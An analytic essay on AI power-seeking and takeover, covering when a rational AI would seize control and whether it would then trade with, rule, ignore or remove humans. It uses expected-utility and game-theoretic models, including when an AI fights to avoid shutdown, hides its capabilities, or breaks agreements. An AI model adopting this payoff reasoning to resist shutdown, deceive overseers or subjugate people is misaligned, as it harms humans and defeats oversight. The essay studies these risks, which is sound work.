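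Their argument seems more convincing when a goal simply lapses than when the machine can predict the change. Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips, and at eleven o'clock an engineer offers to install a new goal at noon. The machine still has its old goal when it decides, so it will usually refuse. Losing a goal may not be irrational, but a machine that maximizes expected utility may still have reason to guard against it.

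In a LessWrong discussion of the timing problem, one critic suspects that the disagreement is only about the word "goal". The critic says the agents we should fear are those that care about an aim the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, when that aim is incompatible with human values. Such an agent would presumably resist losing its aim, whether or not we call it a goal.

### When does convergence predict behaviour?

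Tarsney tries to state what is true in the convergence thesis while assuming little about the agent's goals or surroundings. His agent makes a series of choices, with chance events along the way, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives each outcome a probability, and philosophers call this set of probabilities a *lottery*. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

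He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, but that we know almost nothing about its utilities. Every way of shuffling them among the outcomes is equally likely, no assignment is ruled out in advance, and the agent is not indifferent between all the outcomes. He then compares pairs of situations:

- Suppose situation A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others. The agent can do at least as well in A, and for some goals it can do better. If it breaks ties at random, it is more likely than not to choose A.
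- Suppose that, from any lottery in B, the agent could use A to shift the probabilities slightly in *every* direction. Then it can always do better in A, so it is practically certain to choose A, and it would accept a small enough risk to get there.

Survival fits this pattern fairly well. A living agent can still choose to do nothing, so survival offers every option that death does and usually more. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney thinks the case for resources such as money and energy is weaker, because it takes some idealization to assume they help with every possible goal.

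Gallow objects to simple definitions of power like these. If "power" means an ability to achieve one's ends that has no downsides, then power is bound to be valuable, but so are birthday candles that have no downsides. Tarsney concedes that his first results are elementary but thinks they are still informative, because they imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain a more powerful position.

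A more serious limit is that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one situation rarely offers everything that another does. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank *all* situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. In one situation in a version of his example with four outcomes, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the other situation, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the best expected utility in each situation for two machines that value each outcome at either 1 or 0.

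| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values three of the four outcomes at 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values only one outcome at 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The machine that is easy to please benefits more from protection against the one bad outcome, while the one that is hard to please benefits more from a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which situation gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, until we know which kind is more common.

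The convergence thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer could be better off without it. Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most such agents would be tempted by it unless their prospects were already very good or the costs were very high. The thesis may be of little use for predicting what agents would do where even the strongest have powerful rivals, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

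### Power over whom?

Power in this general sense need not be power over anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if anyone suggested another topping, the rest would agree. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza without having subjugated the others.

When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent has the power to get what it wants only if the others lack the power to stop it. Tarsney leaves open when this would make disempowering others a convergent goal. Even then, the machine might need to win only that conflict. If it wants a mine that people also want, it has to stop them from taking the mine, but it doesn't have to decide where they live or what they say. It might also avoid the conflict by inventing a rustproof steel, which would increase its power to make paperclips without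 taking anything from the miners. We can't tell from the convergence thesis whether ruling people would serve the machine better than trading with them or leaving them alone.

A reason to want power is not always a decisive reason to take it. Thorstad says he could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

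The paperclip machine has no such concern for people, and a machine with only a modest concern might still try to seize power. Suppose a machine assigns a utility of 1 to nearly absolute power and 0 to a failed attempt to seize it (again with invented figures). If it expects a utility of 0.4 from living peacefully with people, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 40%. A second machine that expects 0.95 from peace, because it cares enough about people's freedom or is content enough with what it has, will try only if its chance is above 95%. Both machines have a reason to want power, but with a 50% chance of success only the first would try to seize it.

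## When would ruling humans serve an AI better than trading with them, ignoring them or removing them?

An AI that could overpower people would have at least four options: trade with them, leave them alone, remove them by killing them or driving them off, or rule them. If it cared nothing for them, it would choose whichever option best served its goals.

The paperclip machine therefore has to decide whether to try to seize power and, if it succeeds, what to do with the people it has defeated. The second decision affects the first, because the value of winning depends on what the machine can do afterwards.

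### Conditions for a rational takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, describes three kinds of condition that an AI would normally have to meet before it tried to take power from humans:

- *Agency:* the AI can make plans and compare them, its plans drive what it does, it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers include seizing power.
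- *Motivation:* it cares at least a little about the results of its actions, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- *Incentives:* by its own standards, its best plan for seizing power is better overall than its best plan that leaves humans in charge.

Many systems fail one of these conditions. A program with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from stealing extra computing power but have no time to do it. A language model may be able to write a good plan without planning its own output. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, because companies want systems that can carry out a week-long coding project or run a business. He is less sure about incentives. Instrumental convergence gives an AI some reason to seek power, but he thinks writers on AI risk, including himself, have often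 concluded too quickly from this that it would try.

Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to move abroad and live under a false identity. In his terms, her decision depends on her satisfaction (how content she is with her job), ambition (how much she wants $10 million in a life on the run), inhibition (how much she minds lying and stealing) and failure aversion (how much she fears prison). He thinks an AI's decision would have a similar structure.

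### How likely must success be?

We can turn this into a rule. Let C be the value to the AI of cooperating, W the value of winning, and F the value of trying and failing. W already includes whatever the AI dislikes about the things it must do to win. If p is its chance of success, attempting a takeover has a higher expected utility than cooperating when:

pW + (1 − p)F > C

Subtracting F from both sides gives p(W − F) > C − F. As long as the AI prefers winning to failing, we can divide by W − F:

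p > (C − F) / (W − F)

Suppose a machine values cooperating at 60, failing at 0 and winning at 95 (all figures here are invented). It should try to win only if its chance of success is above 60/95, or about 63%. A second machine that values cooperating at 90, with the other values unchanged, would need a chance above 90/95, or about 95%. It wants victory just as much, but it would be risking 90 to gain 5, because it can already get most of what it wants peacefully.

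A machine whose goal is easy to satisfy is likely to do nearly as well by trading with humans as by ruling them. If it wants a million paperclips a year, it can probably buy enough zinc to make nearly all of them. A machine that wants as many paperclips as physics allows may get almost nothing from peaceful trade compared with controlling all the steel on Earth. If it rates cooperation at 2, on a scale where a failed takeover is 0 and a successful one is 100, a 3% chance of success is enough to make a takeover the better choice.

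The threshold also depends on the values of failing and winning. If failure is worth −100 to the first machine, perhaps because people would use its factories to destroy paperclips, the threshold rises from 63% to 82%. Winning may also be worth less than it seems. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an earlier version of his account, Carlsmith points out that someone might like to be given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want it if he had to bomb it flat to take it. If the war would reduce the value of winning from 95 to 65, the first machine's threshold would rise from 63% to 92%. If winning is worth less than cooperating, the threshold is above 100%, so the machine has no reason to fight even if it is sure to win.

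Bostrom described an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has. Suppose this AI is 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists. A takeover could raise its confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it wouldn't be worth even a 1% risk of someone destroying the paperclip. Carlsmith thinks the example shows how easy Bostrom imagined a takeover would be.

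If a takeover is that easy, failure aversion hardly matters. The machine that values cooperation at 90 would attack if it had a 99% chance of success, because 0.99 × 95 is about 94, more than the 90 it gets from cooperating. Inhibitions also matter less, since an AI with many routes to power can look for one that its inhibitions don't cover. An AI that refuses to lie might find a way to mislead people that doesn't fit its definition of lying. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on this degree of power. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have that much power if AI advanced very rapidly. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist and could help people guard against it.

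### How much is peace worth to an AI?

In a comment on Carlsmith's framework, Matthew Barnett argues that even selfish AIs would usually do better to trade. Wars are expensive, he says, and other AIs would have their own reasons to resist any AI that tried to conquer the world. An AI that wanted paperclips could buy a huge number of them with its earnings if it had the right to sell its labour. Barnett adds that even an easy takeover may not be worth attempting, since the AI might expect to get slightly more of what it wants by compromising.

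Another commenter, more pessimistic than Carlsmith, expects that an AI with values very unlike ours would get almost nothing from the best peaceful option. The two commenters therefore disagree about C in the threshold. Barnett's estimate depends on people letting the AI keep what it earns and spend it on paperclips. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) notes that, at present, developers who found an AI making paperclips against their wishes would soon modify it or shut it down, so it would have little to lose by rebelling.

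Forethought, a research organization, therefore suggests paying AIs to cooperate. The necessary payment depends on how quickly the AI's desire for resources levels off. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its utility rises in a straight line with its resources, it would cooperate only for more than half the universe. But suppose its utility for a wealth of w dollars is:

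u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The first $100 is worth about 0.63 to this AI, and all the wealth in the universe is worth at most 1. A 50% chance of total victory is therefore worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, offering it about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Forethought admits that nobody can yet give an AI such a precise utility function, and that no payment would work if the AI thought it was more likely to win than to be paid.

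It is unclear whether developers will build AIs that are so easily satisfied. *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) cites the argument that developers have strong incentives to build AIs whose goals have no limit in time or space. It argues that such AIs would often benefit from having a great deal of power rather than a moderate amount. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AIs that care about the future without any time limit. People might want an AI to help a company grow over the next five years, but many other tasks take far less time. He allows that training could produce such unlimited concerns by accident. For instance, an AI trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

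### What would the winner do with people?

A successful takeover need not lead to subjugation. Suppose the paperclip machine has taken over and wants zinc from land where people live. The table compares its four options using invented figures, in tonnes of zinc a year or the equivalent.

| Option | Zinc obtained | Cost to the machine | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with free miners | 150 | 115 in payment | 35 |
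| Rule the miners | 100 | 60 for their upkeep, guards and expected losses from revolts | 40 |
| Ignore them and mine elsewhere | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Remove them and use robots | 120 | 90 | 30 |

Here the machine does best by ruling. The miners produce less zinc than free miners would, but the machine saves more on wages than it loses in zinc. If guarding them cost another 10 tonnes, trade would be the best option. If the cost of the robots fell from 90 to 60, the machine would gain most by removing the miners. It would leave people alone if it could get zinc cheaply enough somewhere else and had nothing to fear from them.

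Ruling is the best option only if the miners produce more than it costs to keep and guard them, controlling them is cheaper than paying them, and robots couldn't do the work for much less. Slave-owners have often faced these conditions, but it is less clear that a superintelligence would.

### Punishment and escape

Thompson (2026), an economist, argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that an AI with no concern for human welfare might still not take everything people have. He also uses the example of a paperclip-maker that needs zinc. He starts with humans in a strong position and weakens that position from one model to the next.

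In the simplest model, humans can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and the humans then decide whether to respond. The AI's order of preference is:

theft without punishment > trade > theft with punishment

What the AI will do depends on whether the humans would punish a theft. They will punish it only if letting it pass would harm them more than punishing it would. Suppose the theft would do them 8 units of harm. If punishing it would do them 5, they will punish, and the AI, foreseeing this, will trade. If punishing it would do them 12, they will put up with the theft, so the AI will steal. An AI that cares nothing for people would obey the law in the first case because trading is its best way to get zinc.

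Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas and people can move some of their mining there. The AI can now trade, steal everything, or *skim* by taking only part of what people have. He ranks its yearly payoffs as follows:

S (stealing everything) > T (skimming) > s (what it gets after people have left) > E (trading)

If the AI ever steals everything, people leave for good, so it gets S once and only s in each later year. Let δ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures its patience, meaning how much it values a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. The total value of skimming for ever is T/(1 − δ), while stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when:

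δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If S is 10, T is 7 and s is 2, the AI will skim as long as δ is at least 3/8. With a δ of 0.9, it values skimming at 70 and stealing at 28. With a δ of 0.2, it values skimming at 8.75 and stealing at 10.5, so it takes everything at once.

People in this model can leave any particular ruler, but they may have nowhere to live without a ruler. They are like a worker who can choose her boss but must have one. Their situation is milder than subjugation as long as the rival AIs actually compete, since each has to treat people well enough to keep them.

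### The patient autocrat

If one AI controls everything, or the AIs work together, people may have nowhere to go. For this case, Thompson draws on an argument the economist Mancur Olson made in 1993 about human autocrats. A ruler with a secure hold on a country benefits from its prosperity, because the more his subjects produce, the more he can take. If he took everything this year, they would have little reason to produce much next year, so he does better to tax them and leave them enough to make further work worthwhile.

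The condition for taxing rather than stealing has the same form as the condition for skimming. T is now the yearly tax, and s is what the AI can take from people who have lost the incentive to produce more. With the same figures, the AI taxes people if δ is at least 3/8. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can survive as a backup copy. Some researchers recommend training AIs to care only about the near future, so that the AIs won't seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an AI trained this way that became powerful anyway would have no reason to limit what it took from people.

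Thompson concludes that the AI takes everything, the worst outcome for people, only if humans can neither credibly punish it nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

But the patient autocrat avoids this outcome by ruling. Its subjects cannot resist or leave, and it takes as much of their output as suits it, so it has subjugated them. Thompson presents his result as a reason for optimism about superintelligence, but it is also an argument that subjugating humans could be instrumentally rational. This argument is more specific than the one from instrumental convergence, because it explains what the AI would gain from keeping people alive and under its control.

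Thompson accepts that such an AI might enslave people. He argues that a patient slave-owner would avoid torture that reduced output, and would provide food, health care and education if they increased what it could extract in the long run. This would give some protection to healthy adults and to children who would work later, but none to people too old or ill to work again, unless neglecting them made the others less productive. The AI would also have no reason to allow freedoms that reduced what it could extract overall.

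The model may also understate the value of trade. Thompson assumes that the AI always gains more from taxing people than from trading with them, so his autocrat never trades. But in the table above, free miners produced 50% more than captive ones, and a modest rise in the cost of guards made trade the better option. Thompson partly recognizes this. He suggests that an AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rate, to encourage people to produce more, though it would have to convince them that it would keep to the limit.

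Patience has a less comforting effect on the earlier decision about whether to seize power. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward r in every period while it is running. If it cooperates, humans have a fixed chance q of shutting it down in each period. If it fights, it pays a cost K and earns nothing for one period, but is then safe for ever. With δ as its patience, the two choices are worth:

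Cooperate: r / (1 − δ(1 − q))

Fight: δr / (1 − δ) − K

Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% per period, r is the AI's reward per period, and K is what it loses by fighting, beyond one period's reward. An AI with a discount factor δ of 0.99 values cooperation at about 50r and fighting at 99r − K, so it will fight unless K is more than about 49r. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values cooperation at about 9.2r and fighting at 9r − K, so it will not fight even if K is zero.

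Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes fighting look better than it would be for most AIs. Still, under the two models together, a patient AI has more reason than an impatient one to seize control and to keep people productive afterwards, which makes subjugation more attractive to it.

### Payment in advance

Thompson's last model concerns a very strong AI that has only one chance to take anything from people, perhaps because many other AIs have claims on the same zinc. Thompson adapts it from the economist Peter Leeson's account of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI has no future income to protect, so it might take everything. People could respond to that threat by producing only what they need to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so to get more, it has to pay first and collect later.

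Let E be the value to the AI of the zinc it would buy, and let β, between 0 and 1, be its patience over the wait for delivery. If I is the value of ignoring people and spending its effort elsewhere, it will pay in advance when:

βE ≥ I

If E is 6 and I is 3, it pays when β is at least 0.5. Otherwise it leaves people alone in their poverty.

Thompson calls this the bleakest of his scenarios. Yet the people who sell on credit get the full gains from trade, the highest payoff humans get in any of his models, while the patient autocrat's subjects lose something every year. People may therefore be better off when a powerful AI has no lasting stake in what they produce.

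This result depends on some doubtful assumptions. One is that the AI can take anything people have but cannot force them to mine. An AI strong enough to steal all the zinc could presumably also threaten people into producing more, so refusing to work would give them much less bargaining power. Thompson also changes his ranking of the AI's payoffs. In the patient autocrat model, robbing people who have stopped producing a surplus is better for the AI than trading with them. In the credit model, it is worse than either trading with them or ignoring them, because he assumes that stealing next to nothing is a waste of effort. If he had kept the earlier ranking, the AI would never pay in advance.

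### Would people still be worth ruling?

In all these models, people produce something that the AI wants and cannot get more efficiently without them. Thompson defends this assumption with *comparative advantage*, the principle that one party can gain by leaving a task to another even if it could do the task better itself. Suppose the machine can mine ten tonnes of zinc an hour and a person can mine one. If the machine spent that hour designing factories instead, it would gain 1,000 paperclips. It therefore gives up 100 paperclips for each tonne it mines, and it should leave the mining to people if they ask for less than that per tonne.

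But the machine's time is valuable in this example only because it is scarce. If the machine can build a mining robot that produces zinc for 5 paperclips a tonne, it will not pay a person more than that. *on comparative advantage and agi* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximize output, but does not ensure that anyone earns enough to live on. Horses may still have had a comparative advantage in some kinds of work after engines arrived, but there are far fewer horses now.

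*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky about land. When Europeans reached the Americas, peaceful trade was not necessarily their most profitable course, because the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more than the inhabitants' land. A superintelligence might likewise compare the value of people's labour with the value of the land, energy and materials they use. In the table above, whether the AI does better by ruling the miners or by replacing them with robots depends on this comparison.

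The principle of comparative advantage also assumes that the stronger party has to trade to get what it wants. In the discussion of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, one commenter says that if people could produce more from a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence could, the superintelligence could probably force them to do so. So even if Thompson is right that human work would stay valuable, it wouldn't follow that people would stay free, since an AI would gain the most from subjugating the most valuable workers.

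But people don't always use workers who would be cheap and useful. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for around $5 a day, far less than human cleaners charge and enough for the ants to live on. People can't make a deal with ants, so they don't hire them. The comparison is not exact, because AIs could talk to humans, but AI Impacts concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants would be to us if we could talk to them.

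Whether ruling humans serves an AI best may therefore change over time. An AI that seized power while it still depended on human miners, engineers and power-station staff would have a strong reason to keep them working. That reason would weaken as it built robots to replace them. Unlike Olson's autocrat, who cannot replace his subjects with machines, the AI could tax people for some years and spend the proceeds on making them unnecessary. Its patience would not protect them, because a patient ruler is also more willing to invest in replacing them.

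### An AI with no use for free people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this period of dependence would be short. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence's indifference to people would make it dangerous, even if it had no wish to harm them. It might want millions of strange things, none of which it could best achieve by keeping today's humans "happy and alive and free".

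They imagine that such an AI would begin by hiring people for small tasks whose overall purpose they couldn't see. It would use their help to build factories and supply chains it controlled, then stop relying on humans. It would prefer plans in which other agents made few important decisions, which would give it a reason to avoid long-term trade. It would also have a reason not to ignore people, because they might attack its factories or build another superintelligence that would compete with it for resources.

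Their argument also gives a reason to doubt that the competition protecting people in Thompson's second model would last. Once several superintelligences had agreed how to divide resources, they would not want to share with newcomers. Rival AIs would compete to attract people only while people brought something the AIs wanted.

The weakest part of this argument is its breadth. Yudkowsky and Soares work out the AI's strategy by imagining themselves in its place. This can show that the strategy makes sense for some goals, but not how many real AIs would have those goals. They accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people. Even if free and happy humans were never the best means to an AI's ends, unfree ones might be. Suppose an AI trained on conversations came to want approving replies from humans. It might get more of them from people it controlled than from people who could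 walk away. Robots could not replace these people, because the AI would want replies from humans.

An AI that wanted nothing from people might still rule them to contain them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to permanently remove humanity's ability to build rival superintelligences. It could do this by killing everyone, or by banning advanced computers and watching people closely enough to enforce the ban. If people could never overturn the ban or escape the surveillance, they would be subjugated, even if the AI demanded no work from them.

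This kind of rule would use up the AI's resources and give it no output to tax. Unless the AI cared at least a little about keeping people alive, it would have reason to rule this way only if extermination took more resources. For a time it might, because people would probably fight harder against extermination than against a ban on advanced computers. An AI that was unsure of winning a war could have good reason to choose the ban, but it would lose that reason once it was strong enough to be sure of winning.

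## Would a rational AI keep an agreement it could profitably break?

Suppose the paperclip machine has a deal with the miners. They supply it with zinc, and it pays them and leaves them free. A few years later, it works out that it could make more paperclips by seizing the mines and forcing the miners to work under guard. Does it have any reason to keep the deal?

Korsgaard and Gewirth would say that a rational AI would keep such an agreement, because it must respect other agents. *Contractarian* philosophers try to reach a similar conclusion without requiring the AI to care about anyone. They argue that keeping agreements serves an agent's own ends, even when breaking one looks profitable.

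### Hobbes's Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes answers a character he calls the "Foole". The Foole admits that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them. But he thinks each person must look after his own good, so it is reasonable for him to break a covenant whenever he would benefit, especially if he would no longer have to fear other people's power, as when an heir kills the king to get the crown.

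Hobbes replies that nobody can survive alone where everyone is a potential enemy, so people need allies. Someone who declares that it is reasonable to deceive his allies can join them only if they misjudge him, and he can't reasonably stake his life on that. A rebel can't reasonably expect to seize a kingdom either, and if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way. Both gambles are foolish even if they pay off through an accident nobody could foresee.

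This reply depends on people being roughly equal in power. Hobbes claims earlier in *Leviathan* that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. An AI that still needed human engineers and might lose a war would be in a similar position. But a superintelligence with good reason to expect victory would not be relying on luck. It could make copies of itself instead of looking for allies, and it might leave nobody strong enough to follow its example.

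Hobbes's reply also works best against a Foole who announces his views. A cleverer Foole would keep them to himself. He would still be relying on other people's mistakes, but if he were good at causing those mistakes, relying on them might be reasonable.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to give the Foole a better answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His argument concerns the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The table shows a sale of zinc that no court will enforce, with figures from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026). The machine's payoff comes first.

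| | Miners deliver | Miners don't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Machine pays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Machine doesn't pay | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the miners deliver, the machine gets 5 by not paying and 3 by paying. If they don't deliver, it gets 1 by not paying and 0 by paying. The miners can reason the same way, so each side gets 1 when it could have had 3.

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximizer* makes whichever choice is best for it at the time. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate in return, as long as the arrangement is reasonably fair and leaves it better off than if nobody cooperated. It protects itself against everyone else by acting as a straightforward maximizer would.

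If agents could read each other's dispositions perfectly, constrained maximizers would get 3 from dealing with one another, and straightforward maximizers would never get more than 1. If dispositions were invisible, cheats would prosper. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

We can calculate how translucent they must be. Let r be the proportion of agents who are constrained maximizers. Let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximizer for its own kind and gets cheated. In all other cases both sides refuse to cooperate and get 1. The average payoffs are:

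Constrained: r(3p + 1 − p) + (1 − r)(1 − q)

Straightforward: r(5q + 1 − q) + (1 − r)

Suppose half the population is constrained. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximizers average 1.7 and straightforward ones 1.4, so it pays to be the kind of agent that keeps agreements. If dispositions are harder to read, so that p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the averages are 1.4 and 1.8, and it pays to be a cheat. In general, constrained maximizers do better when:

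p/q > 3/2 + 1/(2r)

When half the population is constrained, p must be more than 2.5 times q, but when only a tenth is, p must be more than 6.5 times q, because there are then fewer good partners and more cheats.

Gauthier concludes that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Critics such as Parfit reply that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that later makes one act irrationally. Once the miners have delivered, paying them only costs the machine money, unless it wants to trade with them again or protect its reputation. The critics seem right about a machine that compares its options afresh each time. Such a machine is not a constrained maximizer, even if it would have gained by becoming one, so it will pay only when it expects to profit.

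An AI that could hide its disposition would have even less reason to change it. A cheating machine that constrained maximizers trusted nine times out of ten would average 4.6 in its dealings with them, while an honest machine could average at most 3.

Great inequality of power causes a different problem. Suppose taking the zinc by force is worth 4 to the machine, and the most it can get from honest trade is 3. The agreement then no longer looks like an improvement. Gauthier objects to using what someone could gain by coercion as the starting point for a bargain. In his story, masters free their slaves in return for a promise to go on serving them, which spares both sides the burdens of coercion. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep terms they accepted only because they were enslaved.

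This is a good reason for an AI not to dismiss its guards just because its subjects have signed a contract, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to free the subjects in the first place.

### Creatures too weak to resist

Hume describes the extreme case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could have no property or rights against us. Since we would command and they would obey, we would not form a society with them, because a society requires some degree of equality.

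Hume's reason is that the rules of justice exist because they are useful to the people who keep them. We respect other people's property partly so that they will respect ours, and creatures who could never threaten our property have nothing to offer in return.

Humans might be the weaker creatures if they lived alongside a superintelligence. They could still speak, reason and make promises, but Hume's creatures are rational too, and their rationality doesn't protect them. Those creatures are protected only by their masters' kindness, which Hume thinks comes from natural human feelings. An AI might lack such feelings, and then it would have no motive to be gentle.

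However, powerful groups can be wrong about how helpless others are. Hume remarks that great superiority over the native peoples of the Americas tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in this position, and that they abandoned the restraints of justice and even of humanity. An AI unsure of its superiority would have some reason to act as if people could still harm it.

Hobbes argued that even if people are unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so others must treat them as equals to get peace. But this gives the weaker side leverage only while the stronger side finds peace with them worth having.

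### Why rational parties fight

An AI might be able to defeat humanity but lose a lot in the attempt. Humans would then be somewhere between Hobbes's rough equals and Hume's helpless creatures, and both sides would seem to have reason to make a deal.

The political scientist James Fearon asked this question about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarizes his argument: war destroys things both sides want, so both would do better to divide what they are fighting over roughly in proportion to their military strength. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans and AIs each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split.

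The same reasoning works when one side is much stronger, but the weaker side gets worse terms. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% of the resources from war, and humans could expect 4%. Any peaceful deal that gave humans between 4% and 24% would be better for both. Under Fearon's argument, such a deal could include people obeying the AI permanently, if they preferred that to a war they would probably lose.

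Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states nevertheless fight. One is that each has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to exaggerate both. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while humans think they have a 60% chance. If war would destroy 20% of the resources, the AI expects to get 56% of the original total by fighting, and humans expect 48%. These add up to 104%, so no division will satisfy both.

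The other reason is that the parties cannot always commit themselves to a deal. Suppose humans have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but the AI is improving quickly and will have a 90% chance next year. If humans fight now, they can expect 56% of the resources. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand at least 72%, leaving them no more than 28%. The AI could promise to demand less, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger. Humans therefore have a reason to attack first, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to hide its progress or strike before they do.

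Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AIs with broadly human capabilities. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't easily tell how the systems work, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. AI capabilities may also jump suddenly, which would make promises hard to believe. The two sides might also lack *focal points*, obvious places to draw a line that each side expects the other to respect. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, designing AIs to be more like humans, and letting them take part in democratic institutions.

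### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

As another remedy, Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. Their proposal is for AIs of *moderate power*, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk by fighting.

Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. Salib and Goldstein argue that a developer whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The first AI then has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to stop it. Salib and Goldstein give this conflict the same payoffs as the sale of zinc, multiplied by a thousand. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

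A peace treaty would not prevent conflict between people and the AI, because if either side broke it and won, no court could punish the winner. Threats of punishment would not deter the AI, since it already expects people to switch it off. People could grant the AI a right not to be deleted, but they would lose roughly as much as it gained, so it would have reason to doubt that they would honour the right for long.

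Ordinary trade is easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it cheated. Each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

This calculation gives a distant exchange the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only for very patient agents. If an agent values each exchange at δ times the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, it is worth 300. AIs might trade so often that they hardly discount from one exchange to the next, but the argument depends on this assumption.

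It also needs trust. With contracts, the two sides are in what game theorists call a *stag hunt*, where cooperating is best if the other side cooperates and attacking is best if it attacks. Let V be the total value of long-term trade, and c the chance that the other side will cooperate. Cooperating is better when:

cV > 5,000c + 1,000(1 − c)

This simplifies to c > 1,000/(V − 4,000). If trade is worth 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will cooperate before it is rational to do the same. If trade is worth 6,000, a 50% chance is enough, and at 24,000, a 5% chance is enough. So trade has to be worth much more than conquest unless the two sides already trust each other. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still exploit AIs safely, because giving up that advantage would make their good faith believable.

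The model leaves out subjugation, which would let the winner attack *and* keep the losers working. Suppose an AI gets 5,000 from a successful attack and then 1 a round from forced labour, instead of 3 a round from trade. Trade now takes more than 2,500 rounds to yield more than conquest. If forced labour is worth 2 a round, trade takes more than 5,000 rounds, and if it is worth 3, trade never yields more. Contract rights therefore give an AI less reason not to rule people than not to kill them, unless people are much more productive when free.

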